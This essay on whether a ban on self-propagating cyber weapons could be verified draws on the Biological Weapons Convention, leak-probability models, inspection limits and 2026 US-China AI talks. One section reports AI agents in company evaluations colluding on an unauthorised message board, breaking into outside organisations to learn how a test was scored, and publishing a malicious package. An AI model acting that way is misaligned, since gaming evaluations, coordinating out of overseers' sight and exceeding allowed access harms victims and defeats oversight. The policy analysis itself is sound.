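Avenhaus also considers false alarms. Suppose a state that complies has a one in five chance of being falsely accused, and would lose 5 if it were. It then loses 1 on average by complying, and we add that 1 to the top of the fraction. This raises the required chance of detection from 33 to 37 per cent if k is 0, and from 7 to 10 per cent if k is 8. False accusations are a real risk in computing because intruders routinely work through other people's machines.

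Detection also has to come early enough to deter cheating. In another of Avenhaus's models, a final inspection is certain to expose any cheating, and the cheater's gain grows with the time until discovery. If a state gains 1 a year from a secret programme and loses 10 when exposed, it benefits from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than ten years, so it will cheat only if it expects to do so. The Soviet Union kept Biopreparat hidden for longer than that. A worm that does its damage in a day may not need to stay hidden at all, because its sponsor keeps whatever the attack achieved. This makes c smaller than it would be for a programme that others can still shut down.

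### Placing three governments in it

Nobody has measured b, k and c for a real government. The numbers in this table are invented and show only how the cases differ.

| Government and weapon | Gain (b) | Own costs (k) | Loss if caught (c) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States in 1972, biological weapons | 2 | 3 | 20 | None |
| Soviet Union in 1972, biological weapons | 10 | 3 | 10 | 35% |
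| Cyber power today, ordinary worm | 5 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| Cyber power today, AI agent it cannot control well | 5 | 4 | 5 | 10% |

The United States had concluded that biological weapons added little to its arsenal, so the benefit, b, was small. Its own costs, k, included safe storage and the risk of encouraging poorer countries to copy it. Because k exceeded b, it had no reason to cheat and could accept a treaty that nobody checked.

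Soviet leaders expected more from the weapons, because biologists had promised them a new technology and the Americans had stopped developing them. They also had less to fear from exposure, since they could veto a Security Council investigation. With no inspectors, the chance of discovery must have looked far lower than 35 per cent.

The Soviet case also shows a weakness in the condition, which treats a state as a single decision-maker. Ovchinnikov and his fellow biologists received the money, but the whole country would have suffered the consequences of exposure. A programme can therefore go ahead even when the state as a whole should expect to lose from it. The same could happen if a cyber agency wants to keep a favourite tool.

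A propagation ban would leave targeted intrusion legal, so for a present-day cyber power, b is only what self-propagation adds to targeted intrusion, which is fairly low for most purposes. But c is low too, since the governments blamed for WannaCry and NotPetya faced little more than criminal charges against individuals and some sanctions. Much therefore depends on k, which is small for a worm whose makers can limit its damage and larger for an AI agent that finds its own way into machines.

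Blowback counts towards k only if the weapon is released or escapes. A government that builds a worm and keeps it in reserve pays for little more than salaries and electricity. But an unused weapon also brings little benefit, especially as the government cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having, so the low cost may not make cheating more attractive.

In the earlier example, b is 10, c is 20 and k is 8. If the government sees a one in ten chance that it will ever use the worm, its expected gain falls to 1 and its expected blowback to 0.8, while the loss from exposure stays at 20. A detection chance of about 1 per cent is then enough to deter it.

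### How suspicion raises the gain

Governments often keep weapons in reserve because they fear what a rival might have. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that weak checks give states more reason to cheat first in case others do.

He assumes that states face one of two situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each prefers to comply if the other complies and to cheat if the other cheats, so the game can end with both complying or both cheating, depending on how much they trust each other.

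Suppose that a worm is worth 5 to a government whose rival complies and 15 to one whose rival cheats, with k at 8 and c at 20. The government's b then depends on what it believes:

- If it is sure that its rival complies, b is 5. This is less than k, so the government has no reason to cheat.
- If it thinks cheating is as likely as not, b averages 10, and the chance of detection has to reach 7 per cent.
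- If it is sure that its rival cheats, b is 15, and the chance of detection has to reach 20 per cent.

An unchecked ban is enough only if the government puts the chance that the other side will cheat below 30 per cent. The American operation that told Moscow about a fictitious weapons programme raised the Soviet estimate of that chance, whether or not it affected the final decision.

Suspicion would be hard to avoid under a propagation ban. The ban would not forbid ordinary hacking, so each side would keep finding the other's intruders in its networks, and some of the intruders' tools would resemble parts of a worm.

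However, owning a worm does little to protect a government from someone else's. Patches and backups work better. The United States took a similar view of biological weapons in 1969, when it saw no need to answer a biological attack in kind. Suspicion should therefore raise b only for governments that want a worm for retaliation or fear falling behind in the technology. Other governments would do better to spend the money on defence.

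### How likely is a leak?

The other half of the problem is p. One part of it, the chance that somebody inside the programme gives it away, has a published model. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a secret as large as a faked moon landing would soon have come out. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability r of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it has come out after t years is

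L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − r)^N])

The term (1 − r)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them does not. The model treats this as a yearly rate of exposure and uses the exponential function, exp, to convert it into a total chance of exposure over t years.

Grimes estimated r from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and he counted as many people as he reasonably could to keep r low.

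| Secret | People counted | Years | r, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

We can use his lowest and highest values of r to compare a large weapons programme with a small one over 16 years, roughly the time between Biopreparat's beginnings and Pasechnik's defection. The results are an illustration, not a forecast.

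| People in the programme | Chance of a leak in 16 years, lowest r | Chance of a leak in 16 years, highest r |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.65% | 32% |

If the cheating condition requires a 33 per cent chance of detection for deterrence, leaks alone would deter the programme of 30,000 people but not the programme of 100, at either value of r. If it requires only 7 per cent, leaks would also deter the small programme at the higher value of r, but not at the lower one. These values differ by a factor of 60, so we can't determine from the model whether the small programme would be deterred in that case.

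### What is wrong with the leak model

Readers soon found a mathematical mistake in the version of the model for secrets whose keepers die or leave. It allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. mjrobbins (2016) objected that Grimes's conclusions survived only because he had not tested them on secrets old enough for deaths to matter. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula for a changing number of people. The formula for a constant number was correct from the start and appears unchanged in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021).

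The assumptions are a bigger problem than the algebra. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes several objections:

- Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many others are still hidden, so r may be too high.
- The three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, which makes their study an odd example of a secret.
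- Grimes counted whole institutions, although far fewer people knew what was going on.
- A leak may not expose anything, because others have to believe it. Some people have confessed to a part in famous crimes without convincing the authorities.

Hagen also reports an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three people who revealed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen thinks this is only partly a problem, since all three had inside access. Grimes accepted that his sample might be biased and that r probably varies a good deal from one secret to another.

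The objection about whole institutions matters most here. If only a tenth of the National Security Agency's staff knew about PRISM, the value of r for those who knew was about ten times higher. The lowest estimate for a programme of 100 people then rises from 0.65 per cent to about 6 per cent, which is almost enough to deter a government whose threshold is 7 per cent.

The same objection lowers the estimate for a Soviet-style programme. At the virus centre in Koltsovo, about 30 of 4,200 employees knew that the work was offensive. If the same share applied to 30,000 people, about 214 would have known. Under the model, the chance of exposure over 16 years would then be between 1.4 and 56 per cent, depending on r. This makes it less surprising that Biopreparat stayed hidden for so long, and suggests that comparing 30,000 people with 100 overstates the difference.

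Hagen's point about belief also applies to weapons programmes, so p in the cheating condition should be the chance of a leak that convinces other governments.

### What AI labour would change

Cyber programmes need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, and AI could reduce the number further. The work includes searching for flaws, writing and testing the attack code, building the routine that spreads it and running the practice network. AI agents did some of this work in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. As agents improve, a state could give them more of it and keep people mainly to set goals, provide computers and check the results.

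According to Grimes's formula, reducing a team from 1,000 people to 100 would cut the chance of a leak over 16 years from about 6 to 0.65 per cent at the lowest r, and from 97 to 32 per cent at the highest. An AI agent also has no conscience, as far as anyone knows, and cannot defect on a trip abroad.

But there are reasons to expect r to rise as the team shrinks. The Soviet Union divided its programme into compartments, but a government could hardly do that with a team of 20 people supervising AI agents, because each of them would need to understand most of the project. Any of them could probably also carry out the whole weapon on a memory stick, along with the instructions that show its purpose, whereas Pasechnik could only describe what he had seen at his institute.

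A government would also have to keep outsiders from watching its agents. If it rented a commercial model, the company running it might notice what the government was doing. The government could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable.

On balance, AI labour would probably make leaks less likely, though perhaps by less than the formula suggests. An arms control agreement should still not depend on a defector to expose cheating.

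### Other routes to discovery

A weapon can escape by accident. Anthrax escaped from the institute at Sverdlovsk, and smallpox escaped from an open-air test in the Aral Sea. Software can escape through mistakes such as a wrong network setting or an infected laptop. Outsiders are more likely to notice a worm than other malware, as they did with Stuxnet.

Investigators may also recover the code and use it to trace the attacker. Brown and Friedman are pessimistic about this because cyber weapons often go unnoticed for years after release, and many lack the identifying features that can help trace a biological agent to its source. But programmers reuse code, and researchers linked WannaCry to North Korea partly because an early version shared code with older tools they had already attributed to North Korean hackers.

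Attackers know that investigators look for such traces. In 2018 a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that these were forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

AI could make code harder to trace, because two governments that use the same open model may end up with similar programs. But an AI agent needs instructions, and if investigators captured a copy that still carried them, they might be able to read its goal in plain language. Stuxnet's analysts, by contrast, had to work out its purpose from the equipment it looked for.

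Rival intelligence services are a third route to discovery. In 2018 the Dutch press reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. An agency with such access could learn of a secret worm before its release. It might not want to tell anyone, because an accusation detailed enough to convince other governments would also show the target how it had been caught. Discovery by a rival therefore often doesn't lead to the public exposure on which c is based, although the rival could still protest in private.

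Computing records are the most promising new source of evidence, but they may be of little use for this ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that verification would probably be much easier if only the most capable AI systems were of concern. Baker also focuses on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. One of his examples is a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model if its offensive cyber skills reach a certain level.

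A self-propagating agent does not need a new model of that kind. The agents that Air and colleagues tested copied freely available models, and Guan and colleagues tested their worm on 33 virtual machines. A state could hide work on that scale in an ordinary office. Records of large training runs might reveal an effort to build a much better hacking model, but not whether anyone later taught it to spread.

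These routes can add up. Suppose a leak has a 6 per cent chance of exposing a programme, and accidents, recovered code and foreign intelligence each have a 10 per cent chance. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 31 per cent. This would easily deter a government that fears its own weapon and almost deter one that does not. But the percentages are guesses, and a careful cheat could lower several of them at once by keeping the project small and never testing the weapon outside a sealed network.

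### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

Some recent evidence on discovery comes from 2026, when AI companies' own agents broke into outside organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

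METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

The victim made the attack public within days, and the agents' owner identified them a week after the attack ended, but the motive was not explained until late August. The investigation covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their actions, but a victim would normally see only what happened on its own machines.

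The Anthropic case took longer to become public. On 30 July the company itself disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The evaluations went back to April, at least three months earlier. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Both companies were willing to admit what had happened, and neither had intended to attack anyone. A government breaking a treaty would not give its agents' records to an outside investigator. These incidents therefore provide little evidence of how quickly anyone could identify a sponsor that wanted to stay hidden, though they do suggest that victims can notice a large attack quickly.

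Defensive tests also give a cheating government a better excuse. If a banned agent escaped, its owner could plausibly say that a defensive test had gone wrong, because such accidents happen. Soviet officials falsely blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on infected meat, and investigators eventually disproved this with a map of the cases and weather records. To disprove a claim about a misconfigured test, investigators would probably need the owner's instructions to the agent.

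### What an inspector would see

Inspectors could raise p if they had the right to visit a suspected cyber centre, but Brown and Friedman doubt that inspectors would recognise a violation. They argue that an offensive centre would look much like any programming company and exactly like a defensive command post, and that its imports would not seem suspicious. A government could also hide the work in any of thousands of private software companies, most of which would object to foreign experts examining their products.

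Offensive and defensive teams need many of the same skills. A table in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs an attacker's ability to develop malware with a defender's ability to develop security tools, and describes the two almost identically apart from their purpose. It also pairs reconnaissance with the study of threats. The clearest contrast is between an attacker's ability to stay hidden and a defender's ability to detect intruders. But even skill at staying hidden would not prove that a team was offensive, because defenders practise against colleagues who play the attacker.

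Under a propagation ban, inspectors would have to decide whether a centre's tools could copy themselves to machines without the owners' consent, which is a narrower question than whether the centre was offensive. A programmer can recognise code that does this. But the peaceful exemption would let defenders keep worms for study, and a government could store the spreading routine elsewhere and add it on the day of an attack. Inspectors would also have to read the code, which is what a cyber agency most wants to keep from them.

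Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Vaynman's Belfer Center seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explained that the information used to check an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities, or targets for an attack.

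Disclosure does more damage to intrusion tools than to most weapons. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was a serious concession, but a missile still works after the enemy learns where it is based. An intrusion tool often depends on a flaw that the target does not know about. Once an inspector has read the code, the inspector's government can warn the software's maker, and the tool may be useless within days. That government can also search its own networks for the same code and find operations that are still running. Most of these tools would be legal under a propagation ban, so an honest state would lose the most from inspection.

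Technology might reduce how much inspections reveal. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing private data. Two governments could in principle build a sealed computer that checked whether a program copies itself and output only yes or no. Both would have to trust the machine, and it could check only the programs that the inspected government chose to submit.

According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. A hidden copy of a worm would be even harder to find, because it fits on any disk, while a nuclear plant is a large building that needs special materials.

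How much of this access a ban needs depends on the cheating condition. If governments fear their own weapons enough that a 7 per cent chance of detection would deter them, investigating worms that have already escaped might suffice, and nobody would have to enter a cyber centre. If better targeting brings k close to zero, the required chance of detection rises to a third in the same example. Inspectors would then probably need to see code that no major cyber power would show them.

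## What does the precedent predict for a cyber ban, and who disputes it?

If the Biological Weapons Convention is a good guide, most governments would sign a ban on self-propagating cyber weapons that included no way to verify compliance. At least one of them would secretly keep building the weapons, and the others would be unable to prove it for years. People who have drawn lessons from the Convention disagree about whether such a ban would still be worth having.

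### The case for verification

Wasil and colleagues compared the Convention with four other arrangements for dual-use technology: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons; the chemical weapons inspectorate; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls. They concluded that verification is essential. In their view, inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements, and the lack of them let the Soviet Union violate the Convention.

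They think AI may have great strategic value, so an AI agreement will probably need strong checks too. Inspectors might need access to code and data centres, and special hardware could detect unauthorised code and alert an international authority.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than "essential". The five arrangements differ in what they control as well as how they check it. A missile silo is much easier to find than a laboratory, so the nuclear treaties' better record may come partly from the technology. Inspection also did not guarantee compliance in the comparison's own examples, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the chemical treaty.

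The Soviet case is still good evidence for Wasil and colleagues' view. Anyone who thinks the leading cyber powers want worms as badly as Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons should probably agree with them.

### The case for a norm without verification

The American political scientist Joseph Nye defended unverified norms in *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* (2018). The Convention has no inspectors to look for weapons, and Nye accepted that its checks were weak and that the Soviet Union had broken it. But he argued that because nearly every country has joined, a state that wants biological weapons has to develop them in secret and faces wide condemnation if the evidence leaks.

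The biological programmes support his claim, because secrecy slowed their research and ruled out using the weapons as a deterrent, even before anyone detected the violations.

Nye doubted that a ban on designing or possessing malicious programs could be reliable, because whether a program is a weapon depends on the intention behind it. He preferred instead a taboo on attacking certain targets, mainly civilian facilities in peacetime. Victims can see a violation of such a taboo without entering anyone's laboratory. A ban on releasing worms would have the same advantage, because a worm leaves copies on the machines it infects.

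American and Chinese experts have proposed broadly similar rules in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to BOL News. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar limits and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wanted the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise both could claim to have it while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom. The proposals, as BOL News reports them, include no inspections.

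Rules like these depend on self-interest. A government has its own reasons to stop a machine from starting a war by mistake, so it may follow the rule even if it can't see whether the other side does. Nuclear arms control offers some precedent. Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but Wasil and colleagues note that both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. Each country could still watch the other's missile bases by satellite, however, and satellites can't be used to count worms.

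Part of the disagreement is about what a ban is for. An unverified ban is unlikely to disarm a government determined to cheat, but it may stop others from starting. Patches and backups protect a state better than a worm of its own does, so the usual objection, that a ban leaves honest states exposed to those that cheat, is fairly weak for worms. An honest state would lose much by giving up worms only if it had relied on them to reach isolated networks or to threaten retaliation.

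### Too early or too vague?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), considers calls for an international AI agreement premature. He thinks the main powers must first see the threat the same way and agree that they need to act on it. He also wants few countries in the negotiations, because each extra participant makes agreement harder. He warns that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States down. In earlier talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

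Lewis sees two possible forms of agreement. One is a political pledge by the leaders of China, Russia and the United States. The other would set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for range and payload. But he thinks we understand AI too poorly to choose thresholds that would last. He would rather amend existing treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

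That advice makes sense for his main subject, the use of AI to design biological weapons. It is less useful for worms, because no treaty bans any class of cyber weapon, so there is no obvious treaty to amend. A propagation ban also wouldn't need a capability threshold, since it would depend on whether a program spreads to strangers' machines.

His account of why biological weapons stay unused is also imprecise. He says nobody has used one except "in a salad bar and a subway car". This omits Japan's attacks on China, and the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway used nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. His point about shared fear applies better to nuclear weapons, because the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides into negotiating. No comparable crisis preceded the Biological Weapons Convention.

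Other sceptics doubt that anyone could define an "AI weapon" clearly enough to ban it completely. A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, and most models have nothing to do with weapons until somebody gives them a task. But biology had the same problem in 1972, and Bijl and colleagues consider the general purpose criterion a lasting answer to it. The doubt is reasonable for AI weapons in general but weaker for self-propagation, because that is a single behaviour that a programmer can recognise in code.

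### Most states would sign, including some that meant to cheat

The Convention's record supports six predictions about a propagation ban without verification. The safest is that many states would join, but their signatures would reveal little about their intentions. States that don't want the banned technology lose nothing by joining, and membership gives cheats a respectable cover. The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret biological weapons programmes while they were members of the Convention.

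The prediction assumes that the treaty would not restrict ordinary hacking, since otherwise the main cyber powers would stay out. It also assumes that refusing to join would be embarrassing. That pressure was not always enough for the Biological Weapons Convention, which France and China joined only in 1984 and Israel has never signed.

The prediction would be wrong if the governments that wanted worms refused to join the ban. The ban would then have fewer members, but signing it would be better evidence that a government intended to comply than signing the Convention is.

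### At least one capable state would keep a programme and call it defence

Soviet institutes told many of their employees that the secret work they did was defensive. A propagation ban would also allow research on live worms, so a cheating agency could make a similar claim. Honest governments might add to the confusion by leaving defensive work out of their yearly reports, as the United States did with its model germ bomblet.

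This claim depends on at least one government wanting a worm to do something that targeted intrusion can't, such as reach an isolated network. It is also difficult to disprove, because outsiders can't tell a well-hidden programme from the absence of one.

The best evidence against this prediction would come from leaks. Between 2013 and 2017, leakers and thieves exposed large collections of hacking tools and documents from American intelligence agencies. If leaks of that size from several countries appeared after a ban and contained no self-propagating weapons, one could reasonably conclude that the main powers were complying.

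### Accusations would go unresolved

The Convention's procedures did not settle either Cuba's or Russia's accusation against the United States. A cyber ban would probably leave accusations unsettled too if it lacked a body that could examine evidence and report its findings without the consent of the accused.

Investigators of worms have some advantages over investigators of biological weapons. Copies of the worm remain on victims' machines in many countries, and private security companies publish their own analyses. Within months of each attack, several governments publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, but neither state has admitted responsibility. The technical facts may therefore be clearer than in biology, even though who ordered the attack remains disputed.

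This prediction would be weaker if an accused government admitted the violation within a few years or prosecuted its own officials for it, or if its allies accepted a finding against it.

### Verification would be hard to add later

The Convention's members failed to agree on a protocol in 2001 and are still discussing whether to negotiate another. Early choices in arms control tend to last, because officials build careers and secret programmes around the existing rules. Under a consensus rule, a single member that is satisfied with those rules can also block any change.

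There are exceptions. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 140 states have since brought such an agreement into force. Members of the chemical weapons treaty voted in 2018 to let their inspectorate name attackers. But both treaties already had inspectors, and no single country could have blocked either change.

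So the prediction applies mainly to a ban that starts with no inspectorate and decides by consensus. Drafters of a propagation ban could avoid much of the problem by creating a small technical body at the start and allowing majority votes. If the Convention's 2027 review conference opened negotiations on binding inspections and they succeeded, adding verification to an existing ban would look more achievable than it does now.

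### States would show more restraint in open use than in secret development

Biological weapons have almost never been used openly since 1945, even by governments that had built them. Releasing a weapon risks harming the owner's own side and provoking retaliation, while keeping a secret stockpile mostly risks embarrassment.

This prediction applies less well to a cyber ban than the others do. States have already released worms, and they can deny releasing them more convincingly than they could deny causing an epidemic. The record supports the expectation that few governments would publicly claim a worm, but it is weaker evidence of how many worms they would release covertly.

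If a government announced that it had used a worm in reprisal and still kept its allies' support, that would count against the prediction. A decade under a ban without a major worm attack would be only weak evidence for it, because no state-made worm appears to have done damage on NotPetya's scale since 2017, even without a ban.

### The ban would erode if worms became easy to aim

Low military value probably did more than the treaty to keep biological weapons out of most arsenals, and the Soviet leadership enlarged its programme once scientists promised better weapons.

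Landmines are a recent example of states leaving a ban when they decide they need the weapon. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland complied with the treaty against anti-personnel mines for years while they felt safer, but in 2025 they began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack.

If AI agents learn to choose their targets reliably, governments may reconsider worms in the same way. But they may not if agents running on an agency's own servers improve just as fast and can do the same job. A ban would probably start to erode when governments claimed that particular worms were defensive, before any of them formally withdrew. If reliable, selective worms became available and the main powers still didn't build them, the norm would deserve more credit than most of the biological record justifies.

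### Criminals and AI companies

A treaty binds governments, so it reaches everyone else only through national law. The Convention's Article IV is meant to bring about such laws. Britain passed one in 1974, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The United States did not pass one until 1990, fifteen years after it ratified the treaty. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws against private groups acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

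Criminal law did not stop the Aum Shinrikyo cult from trying to make biological weapons in Japan, which had been a party to the Convention since 1982. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the international arrangements for biosecurity "outdated, underpowered, and under-resourced" and wants governments to get better at detecting and punishing misuse by both states and non-state actors.

Much of the law needed to ban worms already exists. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined, requires members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime. It exempts tools used for authorised testing, so whether a program is illegal depends on its purpose, as it does under the general purpose criterion.

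Enforcement is the larger problem, because Russia and China have not joined and many criminals work from countries that don't pursue them. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that extorted money by locking victims' files, after the United States asked it to act. Cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. A propagation ban could help by prohibiting states from knowingly sheltering people who release worms, although proving that a state knew would be difficult.

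AI companies don't fit the model so easily, because the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so without instruction from their owners. A law that punishes hostile purpose would not cover these break-ins. Governments would also need rules about negligence, such as a duty to test agents on networks they can't leave. Biological laboratories follow similar containment rules to prevent accidents, whatever the purpose of the research.

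Companies could also police some misuse themselves. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* describes how firms that make DNA to order formed a voluntary group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members check orders for dangerous sequences. AI companies could likewise watch for customers trying to build a worm and warn one another. But a voluntary scheme doesn't bind firms that stay outside it, and nobody can screen requests to a model that people have already downloaded.

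### Additions that would cost little

A propagation ban could include several measures that fall well short of letting inspectors into a cyber agency.

A treaty could require each government to declare which organisations keep live worms for research and what rules they follow, without disclosing any code. A government could file a false declaration, as the Soviet Union did. But an undeclared worm laboratory would itself be a violation, so an accuser would not have to prove its purpose. This would improve on the Convention, whose yearly reports are only politically binding. Foreign spies could also use the declarations to decide where to look, so governments would probably name an organisation and little else.

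The members could also agree in advance how to investigate a suspected release. A victim would invite experts from a standing list to collect code and records from its own machines. This would require no access to the accused country and no vote in the Security Council. It resembles Britain's original proposal for investigating biological attacks. The experts would find it easier to establish how a worm worked and spread than who sent it, because attackers can plant false clues. Victims would have to share records they might prefer to keep private.

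If governments had a duty to report accidents, one that said nothing until others traced an escaped agent to it would be harder to believe when it claimed the agent came from a defensive test. A report could also warn other countries in time if the agent took days to spread.

Governments can't notify each other of AI incidents that companies haven't reported to them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the United States and China would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, which is slow for an agent that spreads by itself.

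Protecting whistleblowers is the measure most likely to expose a secret stockpile. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in 1992 that his country was still developing new nerve agents while it negotiated a ban on them. The authorities jailed and prosecuted him before dropping the case in 1994. A cheating government is unlikely to keep a promise to protect people like him, so offers of asylum from other members would matter more. In the earlier illustration of four routes to discovery, doubling the chance of a leak from 6 to 12 per cent raises the total chance of discovery from 31 to about 36 per cent. Whistleblower protection would add more in the case of companies, because their employees can turn to courts and regulators that the company doesn't control.

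None of this would reliably expose a small, careful programme that never released anything. An investigation procedure and a duty to report accidents would achieve the most for the effort, because they apply after a release, when the evidence is on machines the violator doesn't own. Wasil and colleagues also note that treaties attract members by sharing peaceful technology. A propagation ban could offer poorer countries help repairing vulnerable computers, which would reduce the damage from worms even if some members cheated.

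### American and Chinese talks

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI risks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held a first session just before President Xi visited Washington in September. At the September summit, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

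Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). These topics are close to the subject of a propagation ban, but they concern accidents and criminals more than weapons the two governments might build. In November he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

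A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the talks could serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

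Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's name for AI. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the ministry did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

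If Bessent's account is right, the two leaders have agreed on an unverified norm that lacks even a written text, which the Convention has. It also would not clearly forbid a self-propagating weapon, because a human could decide to release an AI agent that then chose thousands of targets by itself. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The answer would largely determine whether the norm forbids worms.

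A broader treaty looks unlikely for now. At the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

### Autonomous weapons and the British proposal

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show what can happen to a proposed ban when leading armies want the weapon. Governments have discussed the subject at the UN since 2013. In November 2026 they met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which makes decisions by consensus. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The meeting agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times article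 *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

This outcome fits the biological precedent, since armies expect these weapons to be useful and have no obvious substitute for them. It is a less direct guide to a propagation ban, which would leave most hacking legal, but the consensus rule would be just as much of an obstacle. Supporters could leave such a forum and write a treaty among themselves, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a propagation ban without them would bind few of the states best able to build worms.

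On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the Manchester Charter. It would require AI developers to report risks and incidents and let independent experts evaluate their models, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The charter is only a British proposal. If other governments adopted it, they would gain some of the incident reporting that a propagation ban needs, though mainly for accidents at companies and much less for weapons that governments build.
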